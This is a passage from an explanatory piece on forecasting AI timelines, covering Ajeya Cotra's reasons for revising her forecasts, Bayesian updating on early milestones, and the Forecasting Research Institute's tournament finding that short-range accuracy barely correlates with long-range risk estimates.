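Cotra's reason is a better argument for a smaller revision than for none. Suppose a forecaster gives an extreme milestone a 10% chance of arriving by some date. If easy milestones are 1.5 times as likely to come early when the extreme one will arrive by that date as when it won't, then seeing them come early should raise the forecaster's probability to about 14%, by Bayes' rule. If they are only 1.1 times as likely, it should rise to about 11%. Cotra's other reason was that people she respects had already thought her January forecasts too aggressive.

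In a broader test of the link between short-range and long-range forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use the tournament's short-range scores to decide whose estimates of catastrophic risk deserve more trust.

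This is weaker evidence about AI timelines, because the scores also covered climate, weapons and biology, and the long-range questions were about risks. Someone could expect advanced AI soon and still think it safe. Luck may also have hidden a real correlation. If luck accounted for four-fifths of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.13, which is not statistically significant among 169 people.

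More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether the people who were accurate after two or three years were also accurate after eight. On one of those questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%.
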